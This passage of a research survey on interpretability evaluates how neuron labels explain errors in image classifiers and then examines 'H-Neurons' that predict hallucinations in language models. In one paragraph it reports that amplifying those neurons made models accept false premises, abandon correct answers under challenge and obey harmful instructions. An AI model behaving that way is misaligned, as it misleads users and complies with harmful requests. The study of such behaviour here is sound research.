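| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
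|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 has about eight times the effect of an average image, so starting with those images makes some sense. But a label based on them leaves out more than 98% of the neuron's effect. The measurement is especially relevant to errors. Removing a neuron changes the loss little when the network is confidently right, so much of the total effect probably comes from images where it is wrong or unsure.

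Looking only at a neuron's top images could mislead a developer. For example, one neuron activates most strongly on snow and skiing, but also responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals. If a developer flagged it because it was active on misclassified dogs and then looked at its top images, they would probably conclude that snow in the background causes the errors, when the neuron may be responding to the dogs themselves. SemanticLens scores how polysemantic a neuron is by checking whether its example images fall into two dissimilar groups. That score would probably not identify this neuron as polysemantic, because the examples all come from its strongest activations.

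Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to all its activations:

$$\text{activation}\approx w_1\,P(\text{snow})+w_2\,P(\text{dog})+\dots$$

Each $P$ is the probability that the concept appears in the image. On new images, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of a ResNet-50's second-last layer, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. A harder test was to replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how well this preserved the network's loss, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the result of replacing every activation with the neuron's average. The new descriptions scored 0.07, and none of the earlier methods scored above about 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple description.

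Those tests rely on another AI model to judge which concepts an image contains. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used people instead. Earlier studies had asked people only whether a label fitted the images that activated a neuron most, but this one estimated how well the label matched the neuron's activations across all images. Choosing the most informative images to show made the evaluation about 30 times cheaper than choosing them at random. The best method was again the one from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, limited to one concept per neuron. The average correlation between its labels and the neurons' activations was only between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the network and on how the researchers combined the ratings.

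Labels drawn from a neuron's top images can also misdescribe those images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" from images that highly activated a neuron in a ResNet-18. When the labels were tested, the neuron's activation rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat".

### Why wrong predictions are a special case

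Shi and colleagues argue that labels based on a neuron's inputs are particularly unreliable when the network is wrong. Such labels describe what is in the images that activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the network's answer. The distinction matters little when the prediction is correct, because a neuron that responds to foliage and supports "landbird" is then usually activated by a picture of a landbird in a forest. On the misclassified gull, the neuron still responds to foliage, but it makes the network answer "landbird" for a picture that doesn't contain one.

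MICLIP therefore learns to map a layer's activations into CLIP's embedding space, close to both the image and the name of the class the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right. To test this mapping, the researchers used it to pick the five neurons most related to each ImageNet class and set them to zero. In a ResNet-50, accuracy on the class fell by 17.2 points, compared with 12.3 points for the five neurons that CLIP-Dissect picked. In a vision transformer, the drop was only 0.04 points for both methods, so neither found neurons that mattered much.

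This supports the claim that labels should take outputs into account, at least for the ResNet-50. But Shi and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of labels on right and wrong predictions, so their results don't show whether labels are worse on wrong ones. Their direct evidence about errors is a single example, an image of a sea anemone that a CLIP model classified as a feather boa. They translated each layer's activations and found the layer where "feather boa" became a better match than "sea anemone", which shows where the error appears but doesn't identify the neurons behind it.

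Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, provide better evidence that a neuron can contribute to an error for a reason its main label doesn't cover. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, described neurons in CLIP by the effect they have on the output through later layers. Many neurons matched unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, and one matched stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of bullmastiffs. They then generated images containing concepts that shared neurons with an incorrect class, and CLIP often misclassified these images. In those errors, a neuron pushes the network towards a class because it has responded to a concept unrelated to that class.

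Gandelsman and colleagues also found that each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, which seems to conflict with the table above. The two studies used different networks and measured different kinds of effect, and Gandelsman and colleagues selected images by the size of the effect rather than by activation. In any case, 2% of 50,000 images is 1,000, far more than the 15 to 100 that most labels are based on.

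### How often a neuron fires without its concept

A developer who sees a "buffet" neuron fire on a misclassified image will want to know how likely the image is to show a buffet. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tried to answer this for 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. Their labels came from concept induction, in which a program searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for the ones that best describe the images activating a neuron. For each label, they collected images from Google with and without the concept and counted how often the neuron fired.

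The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways) was active on 95.5% of the images that showed one. It was also active on most of the images that didn't, unless the threshold was high:

| Activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum | Google images without the concept | ADE20K images without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 85.0% | 44.9% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% | 34.3% |
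| Above 40% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Above 60% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The network was trained on ADE20K, a collection of scenes. In both sets of images, neurons rarely activate very strongly when the concept is absent, but they often activate moderately. This is direct evidence that a neuron's label can be reasonable for its strongest activations and nearly uninformative for moderate ones, where many errors may lie.

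Dalal and colleagues call these percentages error margins and interpret them too favourably. The "buffet" neuron's activation exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. But the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 images in 1,000 show a buffet and the neuron responds to all of them, it also responds to about 123 of the other 990, so about 92% of its detections are wrong.

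The margins also transfer unevenly to new images. Dalal and colleagues tested whether each of 33 labels had a lower rate on ADE20K than on Google images at each threshold. The rate was significantly lower for 13 labels at the lowest threshold and 23 at the highest. For "crosswalk", the rate above the 40% threshold rose from 1.5% on Google images to 9.8% on ADE20K.

A label is much more reliable when several neurons are active together. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 54.9% of images without a skyscraper. That neuron and three others were all active on only 13.1% of those images, but on 80.6% of images with a skyscraper. A developer who finds several flagged neurons with the same label can therefore trust the label more than if only one neuron had it, provided that all of them are active on the errors.

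### Labelling the errors separately

A neuron may respond to different things in correct and incorrect predictions, so one could label it twice, first from correctly classified images that activate it and then from misclassified images of the same class that activate it to a similar degree. If both labels are "foliage", the usual label probably holds on the errors. If the first is "foliage" and the second is "brown plumage", the neuron is polysemantic and its usual label would have pointed to the wrong cause.

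No published study appears to have done this for single neurons, though some come close. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines images that activate a network's class outputs at different levels, and finds that levels below the top can reveal wrong labels, unusual images and spurious patterns. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* compares correctly classified trucks with misclassified ones, using heatmaps of how strongly a ResNet-18 represents concepts such as "metallic" and "wheels". It studies concepts instead of neurons and covers only 22 misclassified trucks, attributing 8 of the errors to the earlier layers and 14 to the later ones.

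*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) examines individual units in a bird classifier whose units are either on or off. On correctly classified Bewick's wrens, the five most important units are on, on, off, off and on. On one misclassified wren they are on, off, on, on and off, so four of the five differ. Each unit keeps the same label in both cases. A language model produced the labels from the names of the classes that turn a unit on or off, without using any misclassified images, so we can't tell from them whether a unit came on for its usual reason.

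The remedy has its own problems. SemanticLens needs about 30 images per neuron for a stable result, and many classes have fewer misclassified images than that. Two labels can also differ by chance or because they are synonyms. A developer could estimate how often this happens by randomly splitting the correctly classified images in half, labelling the neuron on each half and comparing the labels. The model that provides the labels may also fail on images that the network misclassifies. In the truck study, CLIP misclassified 6 of the 28 trucks that the ResNet-18 got wrong, so only 22 remained for the comparison.

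A more basic problem is that misclassified images often have something in common regardless of which neuron is being examined. If most misclassified waterbirds are on land, a method that describes what the images share will label nearly any neuron "forest", including one that responds to brown plumage. The method should therefore compare misclassified waterbirds on land that activate the neuron with similar ones that don't. Contrastive Semantic Projection could do this with little modification, but it would need even more misclassified images.

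Editing the misclassified image avoids some of these problems. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs. When they removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation fell almost to zero. A developer could likewise replace the foliage behind the misclassified gull in one edit, change the colour of its plumage in another, and see which edit lowers the neuron's activation. This would test the label on the error itself, at the activation level that occurred there. But the editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or damages the rest of the picture, so the developer would have to check the edited images by eye and compare them with edits that leave both the foliage and the plumage alone.

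## What biases have such analyses found in image classifiers?

Few studies trace misclassified pictures to labelled neurons and then test those neurons. One study that does so examines pictures that a widely used classifier wrongly labels "bee".

### Petals, greenery and bees

The classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An earlier method, which generates captions for pictures and looks for keywords they share, had suggested that this network associates bees with flower petals. A shared keyword doesn't show that petals cause the answer, so Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, looked for the neurons involved. Their method works backwards from the "bee" logit:

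1. Cut the pictures that the network calls bees into patches of three sizes, and find the 50 patches with the highest "bee" logit.
2. Estimate how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributes to the logit on those patches, and keep the 16 with the largest contributions.
3. Find the patches that most activate each of these neurons, and group neurons that respond to similar patches. A polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups.

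In the network's last convolutional block, this gave three groups, which responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Cao and colleagues then scored how strongly each group responded to a misclassified picture:

$$M=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{a_j}{a_j^{\max}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $a_j^{\max}$ is the neuron's highest activation on the dataset, and the product covers the five neurons most typical of the group. Because this is a geometric mean, one inactive neuron lowers the score sharply. If four neurons are at 80% of their maximum and the fifth is at 1%, the score is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.64.

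Most of the false positives scored high for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues masked the groups of neurons for these features, the probabilities changed greatly and the network stopped predicting "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect. The pictures whose "bee" logit fell most when they masked a group contained that group's feature, which supports the groups' labels.

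So the network depends on these neurons to classify these pictures as bees. But random neurons are a weak control, because NeurFlow had picked the 16 neurons with the most influence on the "bee" logit out of 2,048. Masking them would probably lower that logit whatever they responded to. Cao and colleagues don't report how often the new prediction was correct, or the average effect over all the false positives.

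The analysis also lacks a comparison set. Bees often sit on flowers, so the petal neurons are probably active on correctly classified bees too. Comparing the false positives with flower pictures that the network doesn't classify as bees would be more informative. If the petal neurons are just as active on those, something else must distinguish the false positives. Some false positives may not be mistakes, since ImageNet gives each picture one label and a picture labelled "daisy" may also show a bee.

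### Comparing two opposite kinds of error

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, describe their method as label-free, but this means only that nobody has to label the biases. It needs the true class of every image in a held-out audit set, and it relies entirely on the errors. For the class "waterbird", it works like this:

1. Cut the images that the network calls waterbirds into patches and record the activations just before the decision layer. Approximate them as sums of ten fixed patterns, each in a non-negative amount. Each pattern is a "concept" that combines many neurons.
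2. Take every waterbird that the network missed and every landbird that it called a waterbird. Change the activations $a$ in the direction that most reduces the loss: $a'=a-d\,\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$.
3. Check which concepts are present before and after this step. A concept's score is the average of two shares, namely the missed waterbirds on which the step switches the concept on and the false waterbirds on which it switches it off. (Changes in the opposite direction count against it.)
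4. Flag concepts that score above 0.55.

The reasoning is that a waterbird the classifier misses still has a waterbird's features but may lack the water background, while water may be the only waterbird cue in an image of a landbird misclassified as a waterbird. This method avoids a problem with NeuroInspect, which could label a bill neuron "insufficient" even when the bill was fully visible. With this method, a bill concept that is already present can't be switched on, so it adds nothing to the score.

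Vitry and colleagues multiply the gradient by 20,000. If that makes the step much larger than the original activations, its result depends almost entirely on the decision layer's weights, so the score only compares how often a concept is present in the two kinds of error. In the imagined Waterbirds network from earlier, water is behind 7 of the 60 missed waterbirds and 93 of the 98 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. If the step always switches water on for the missed waterbirds and off for the mistaken landbirds, the water concept scores (0.88 + 0.95) / 2, or about 0.92. A bill concept that is present on every waterbird and no landbird scores zero.

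Like NeuronTune, this method is weak on birds that look alike. If the network misses waterbirds whose bills are hidden and misclassifies landbirds with hooked bills as waterbirds, the bill concept will be inactive in the first group and active in the second, as a bias would be.

Vitry and colleagues tested the flagged concepts by removing them from the activations, without retraining the network, and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random concepts. They used a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 on CelebA's blond-hair task.

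| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Without flagged concepts | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Without random concepts | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is fairly convincing because the flagged concepts matched the backgrounds, and an image-labelling model described them with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On CelebA, the result for random concepts has an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the 8-point advantage of the flagged ones could easily be due to chance. The flagged CelebA concepts had little correlation with gender, the known bias, but seemed to represent hair shape and length, which may stand in for gender.

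The 0.55 threshold is less reliable than the Waterbirds result suggests, because Vitry and colleagues chose it after seeing which scores corresponded to backgrounds on that dataset. They also report that no concept scored above 0.7 in unbiased networks trained on coloured digits, so a score between 0.55 and 0.7 could be a false alarm.

### Neurons in crop and weed classifiers

Agricultural image classifiers have shown a bias that nobody introduced on purpose. An earlier study trained networks on whole pictures of plants and then tested them on 20-by-20-pixel patches, most of which showed little or none of the plant. On several datasets the networks did much better than chance, so they must have learned something from the surroundings.

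Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, studied what neurons in agricultural CNNs respond to, but didn't compare correct and incorrect predictions. They examined four architectures on five datasets, at three depths and five patch positions. In each layer they selected 50 neurons, favouring those whose activations varied most and correlated with the network's confidence.

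Each patch was described by measurements of its edges, textures and other visual properties. Concept induction then searched for a rule, such as a range of values for some texture measurement, that separated patches with strong activation from those with weak activation. A rule was validated if the neuron was significantly more active on new patches that satisfied it, with at least a medium effect. A medium effect means that in about two thirds of random pairs, a patch that satisfies the rule activates the neuron more than one that doesn't.

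Dalal and colleagues tested 48,013 pairs, each matching a neuron with a family of measurements, and 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones. Edge measurements had the highest pass rate, 64.5%, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, where most kinds of measurement passed most often.

Their main finding about bias is that the validation rate did not correspond to the severity of the bias, which they measured in percentage points above chance. The table below shows ratios calculated from their figures.

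| Dataset | Accuracy on patches | Chance | Points above chance | Ratio to chance | Validated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50% | 41.1 | 1.82 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50% | 20.2 | 1.40 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20% | 13.6 | 1.68 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 7.8 | 1.86 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 | 1.7% | 0.98% | 0.7 | 1.73 | 28.0% |

Sugarcane, which they class as moderately biased, has the highest validation rate, and Cassava, which they class as strongly biased, has the lowest. But this mismatch depends on how one measures bias. If we divide accuracy by chance instead of subtracting chance, Sugarcane becomes the most biased dataset, and the five datasets rank the same by bias as by validation rate, except that the last two swap places. The ratio has its own faults (with two classes it can't exceed 2), and five datasets are too few to conclude that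 bias and validation rate are related, but the data don't clearly show that they are unrelated.

There is also little reason to expect a close relationship, because a validated rule means only that a neuron responds to some texture in the patch, and a network can have many such neurons without using them to choose a class. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations don't show which features influence the network's decisions, and propose changing the features to find out.

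### Working with named concepts

Some methods compare correct and incorrect predictions using concepts named in advance rather than individual neurons. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* does this with semantic heatmaps. It maps a ResNet-18's activations into CLIP's embedding space and checks, for every pair of 18 concepts, which one the image resembles more. A truck, for example, should resemble "wheels" more than "ears". Each cell of the heatmap gives the share of images for which one such comparison holds. Subtracting the heatmap for errors from the one for correct predictions shows where the two differ.

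The analysis of trucks includes 72 comparisons between a relevant concept and an irrelevant one. In ten of these, the result for errors attributed to the network's earlier layers differed from the result for correct predictions by 0.25 to 0.45. Eight of the ten involved wheels or text, so the researchers conclude that the network has trouble with both. This evidence is weak, because only eight errors were attributed to the earlier layers, and two images are enough to produce a difference of 0.25.

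The researchers tested the attribution more thoroughly by planting faults in the network. After they randomised the weights of two neurons in every convolutional layer, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the earlier layers. After they randomised weights in the decision layer, it attributed 98% to that layer. But when they damaged a single block of the earlier layers, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the decision layer. The method can therefore identify the wrong part of the network, and so the wrong neurons.

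*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) compares a network with its dataset, without using errors. For each class, its tool BAGEL calculates how often a concept appears in the images. It also trains a simple classifier to detect the concept from each layer's activations, and averages the classifier's probabilities. A graph then links classes to concepts and marks links that are strong in the network but weak in the data. BAGEL marked "forest", "mountain" and "wood" in a DenseNet-121 that distinguishes huskies from wolves, and "brown" and "forest" in a ResNet-50 that distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes.

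These marks may come from the concept classifiers rather than the network. Chorna and colleagues weighted the training examples so that images with and without a concept counted equally. A classifier that had learned nothing would then give every image a probability of about 0.5, which is also the threshold for a strong link. So if 20% of wolf pictures show a forest and a layer contains no information about forests, the graph could show a bias towards forests that is absent from the data. ImageNet's mislabelled "kit foxes" also weaken the fox example.

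*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that concept classifiers often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, a "forest" classifier might partly detect wolves. Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a concept in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

A concept bottleneck model removes this doubt by design. It first predicts a list of named concepts and then chooses the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE, from Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, uses this structure to sort errors into groups:

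1. For each misclassified image, estimate how much the class prediction would change if someone set a concept to "present" or "absent". Keep the concepts with the largest effects for each class.
2. Group the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts, so that errors in the same group share the same concept mistakes.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that do most to determine which images belong to it.

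Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error groups, such as waterbirds on land. They matched each known group to the most similar discovered group and checked the discovered group's ten most typical images. Between 83% and 100% of these images belonged to the known group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino, an earlier method. The test somewhat favours CB-SLICE because its list of concepts included the attribute that defined each known group.

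The first step also favours concepts that the model is unsure about, because it weights each possible value of a concept by the probability that the model gives it. If the model is 99% sure of a wrong value, correcting it gets a weight of only 0.01, even if the correction would fix the answer. Since CB-SLICE requires concept annotations anyway, it could instead set each concept to its true value and check whether the predicted class becomes correct.

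CB-SLICE also found errors that nobody had planted. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, one group contained sums in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. Another group contained landbirds that the model misjudged as medium-sized and classified as waterbirds. About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized in that dataset are waterbirds, so size may itself be a misleading cue. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

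In some groups, the model identified every listed concept correctly but still chose the wrong class. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to rare combinations of concepts. For example, blond men without a big nose make up about 1.5% of one dataset, while the corresponding group of women makes up about 22%. In such groups, a search for a neuron that detects a concept incorrectly would find nothing.

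A list of neurons is useful mainly because it lets developers run tests on the network that made the mistakes. CB-SLICE allows direct tests of concepts, but only in a model built for that purpose, which may fail for different reasons than the developer's existing model. The heatmaps and BAGEL describe an existing network but don't provide a direct way to switch off "wheels" or "forest" in it. NeurFlow could find green backgrounds without having "green background" on a predefined list of concepts, and then mask the corresponding neurons.

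A direction that combines many neurons can also have this advantage. Vitry and colleagues can remove such a direction, which may cause less unintended harm than masking neurons that also respond to other things.

### Which biases were new, and who has confirmed them?

Researchers can test a method by planting a bias and checking whether the method finds it. A previously unknown bias is more useful for a developer to find, but it is also more likely to be a mistake, so it needs to be confirmed in another way.

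| Finding | Origin | Test of whether it affects answers | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds in Waterbirds | Planted | Removing concepts beat removing random ones | Known from how the dataset was made |
| Petals and "bee" | Suggested earlier | Masking neurons | Two research groups, using captions and neurons |
| Green background and "bee" | New | Masking neurons | None found |
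| Hair shape and "blond" | Partly new | No clear advantage over random concepts | None found |
| Surroundings in crop pictures | Known from patch tests | Patches alone, but not the neurons | Patch tests only |
| Wheels and text in missed trucks | New | None | None found |
| Forest in the wolf and fox networks | New | None | None found |
| A 3 read as a 2, and medium-sized landbirds | New | Changing concepts, but no check on new data | None found |

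In the cases from earlier sections, VisCUIT found a bias that its developers had planted. Dreyer and colleagues tested their own melanoma findings, which still lack independent confirmation.

The petal finding has the most support, since one group found it in captions and another in neurons. But the second result is not fully independent, because Cao and colleagues knew of the first group's claim and were checking it on the same network. The agricultural evidence is even less independent, because Dalal also worked on the earlier patch study.

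Researchers are also finding new candidate biases faster than anyone is checking them. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically searches a vision transformer for concepts that strongly influence a class's main concept but rarely appear with it in pictures of the class. It reports spurious correlations for freight cars and hummingbirds. The search doesn't require misclassified images, so it could find a bias that has not yet caused errors, but it provides no evidence that the bias leads to wrong answers. For the bees, another team could get that evidence without examining the network's internals, by replacing the greenery in the false positives with a plain background and counting how many the network still classifies as bees.

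## Do language models have neurons that mark wrong answers?

Language models can hallucinate, which means they make plausible but false statements. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how neurons respond on hallucinations and on right answers, and found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict fairly well which kind of answer it is giving. Several groups have since run the same search or a similar one, so there is more independent evidence about these neurons than about most of the biases found in image classifiers.

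### How the search works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer includes a feed-forward network, whose neurons respond to the current token and add their outputs together. Gao and colleagues searched these neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters:

1. Ask the model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times each with some randomness. Keep 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. A reply such as "I don't know" doesn't count as a wrong answer.
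2. Mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name or a date.
3. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output on the answer tokens and, separately, on the rest of the response.
4. Train a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of hallucinations from everything else. An L1 penalty keeps most of its weights at zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

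The measure of contribution in step 3 is

$$\text{CETT}_j=\frac{\lVert h_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's output, $h_j$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to it, and the bars stand for length. A strongly active neuron gets a low value if its output weights are small, which is an improvement on counting activity alone. But length ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards a wrong answer gets the same value as one that pushes equally hard against it.

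The filter in step 1 removes answers that were wrong only by chance, but it also means the right and wrong answers always belong to different questions. Questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are probably about more obscure things. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would then be more active on the hallucinations, whether or not it affects the answer. The remedy with Waterbirds was to compare birds of the same true class. The equivalent here would be to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, but step 1 removes the questions that have both.

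Step 4 may also select neurons that are unrelated to errors. The 2,000 responses give 4,000 sets of measurements, half from answer tokens and half from other tokens, and only the 1,000 hallucinated answers are positive examples. A neuron that is active on every answer, right or wrong, and on nothing else would be active on all 1,000 positive examples but only 1,000 of the 3,000 negative ones, giving it a Tarantula score of 0.75. Gao and colleagues included right answers among the negative examples to keep such neurons out, but a positive weight on this one could still help the classifier separate positive from negative examples.

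### How well the neurons detect hallucinations

Gao and colleagues compared a classifier that uses the H-Neurons with one that uses the same number of random neurons. They trained both on TriviaQA only, then tested them on new TriviaQA questions, questions from web searches (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. Each cell shows the accuracy with H-Neurons first, then with random neurons.

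| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
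| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On real questions, the H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every comparison, by 7 to 20 points. The results were less consistent on questions about invented things. Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons did worse than random neurons, while random neurons from Mistral-7B already reached 80.9%. That 80.9% suggests that the two kinds of response differ in some obvious way, perhaps because the model names a manufacturer in one kind and declines to in the other.

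Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, of which 0.02 per thousand, or about nine, are H-Neurons. The comparison is therefore between nine neurons that did well in training and nine drawn at random. It shows that choosing neurons helps when the set is this small, but another nine might have done as well.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With some exceptions, larger factors made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up right answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. But some H-Neurons could produce a similar pattern if they simply mark the act of giving an answer.

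On a personal website, Nguyen describes a replication on Gemma-3-4B in which 38 selected neurons detected hallucinations with 76.5% accuracy, close to the original's 76.9%. Amplifying these neurons made the model follow misleading text 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. The result on harmful instructions did not hold up, and Nguyen, in *Progress*, attributes the original trend to cutting responses off after 256 tokens. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, scaling the neurons changed how the model complied but not how often.

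### Five checks on the selected neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* is a more systematic retest. It selects neurons in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, then applies five checks to see whether the selection found anything specific.

Detection itself replicated. The retest measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random right answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only four to nine neurons, Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The researchers say this exceeds the original result on two of the three datasets, but they compare how far their AUROC was above 0.5 with how far the original's accuracy was above that of random neurons. When they weighted hallucinations and right answers equally, accuracy on TriviaQA was 71.2%, somewhat below the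 76.9% that Gao and colleagues reported for a Gemma model of the same size.

The researchers first checked whether each selected neuron had a close substitute, meaning another neuron in the network whose contribution was strongly correlated with its own (above 0.7 in either direction). They found one for 19 of the 22 neurons selected on the three datasets. Such substitutes matter because the L1 penalty, as in NeuroInspect, is the same however a given total weight is divided between interchangeable neurons. If two neurons always make the same contribution, small chance differences in the training data determine which one gets the weight, and the other may get zero despite carrying the same information.

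The figure of 19 out of 22 would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for randomly chosen neurons. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and perhaps most of them have a close match somewhere.

For the second check, the researchers drew five new training sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and selected neurons again on each. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share six or seven. This is far more than chance would produce, but about a third of the list still changes when the training data are resampled.

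For the third check, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which tends to spread weight across interchangeable neurons. They compared the original selection with the same number of top-ranked neurons under L2. The two sets shared only one of ten neurons on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ and none of four on NQ-Open. This largely repeats the first finding, because a neuron with many substitutes gets only a small share of the weight under L2 and may fall in the ranking however informative it is.

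Another check is to compare the neurons selected for different datasets and models. In Gemma, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three neurons appeared both in Gemma's selection for TriviaQA and in MedGemma's for BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also among the four shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma. The top-ranked neuron in Nguyen's replication is a different one, neuron 4288 in layer 20.

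Classifiers transferred between datasets better than the lists of neurons did. A classifier trained on BioASQ scored 0.646 on NQ-Open, even though the two datasets shared no selected neurons. One would expect this if many neurons carry overlapping information and each search picks a few of them.

### Why removing the neurons did not reduce errors

For the remaining check, the researchers set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, and compared the model's accuracy on 500 questions with its accuracy when they did the same to random neurons from the same layers.

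| | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy in both models, but it should have raised accuracy if those neurons produced hallucinations. The researchers take the drop as evidence of causal control, because it was statistically significant and removing random neurons didn't reproduce it. But the significance test compared the altered model with the unchanged one, not with a model missing random neurons. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell 2.4 points without the selected neurons and 1.4 points without random ones, a difference of five questions out of 500.

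The reported p-value (p < 0.001) may also be too low. A net loss of 12 right answers in 500 would produce it only if almost every changed answer went from right to wrong. The researchers more likely pooled their five runs, and if those runs used the same questions, the results were not independent.

The retest paper suggests that its effects were smaller than the original's because it labelled answers more strictly and selected fewer neurons. Stricter labelling can't explain much, since Gao and colleagues also kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers. Four other differences between the studies seem more important.

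The most obvious difference is the sign of the weights. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is wrong. The retest kept every neuron with a nonzero weight. A neuron with a negative weight contributes more when the answer is right, so removing it could easily do harm. The number of negative weights among the retest's nine neurons isn't reported, but two or three could be enough to change the result.

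Gao and colleagues also chose the L1 penalty strength that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. This favours a good outcome, because it steers the search away from sets of neurons whose suppression makes the model worse. The retest fixed the penalty in advance, which makes its intervention a fairer test.

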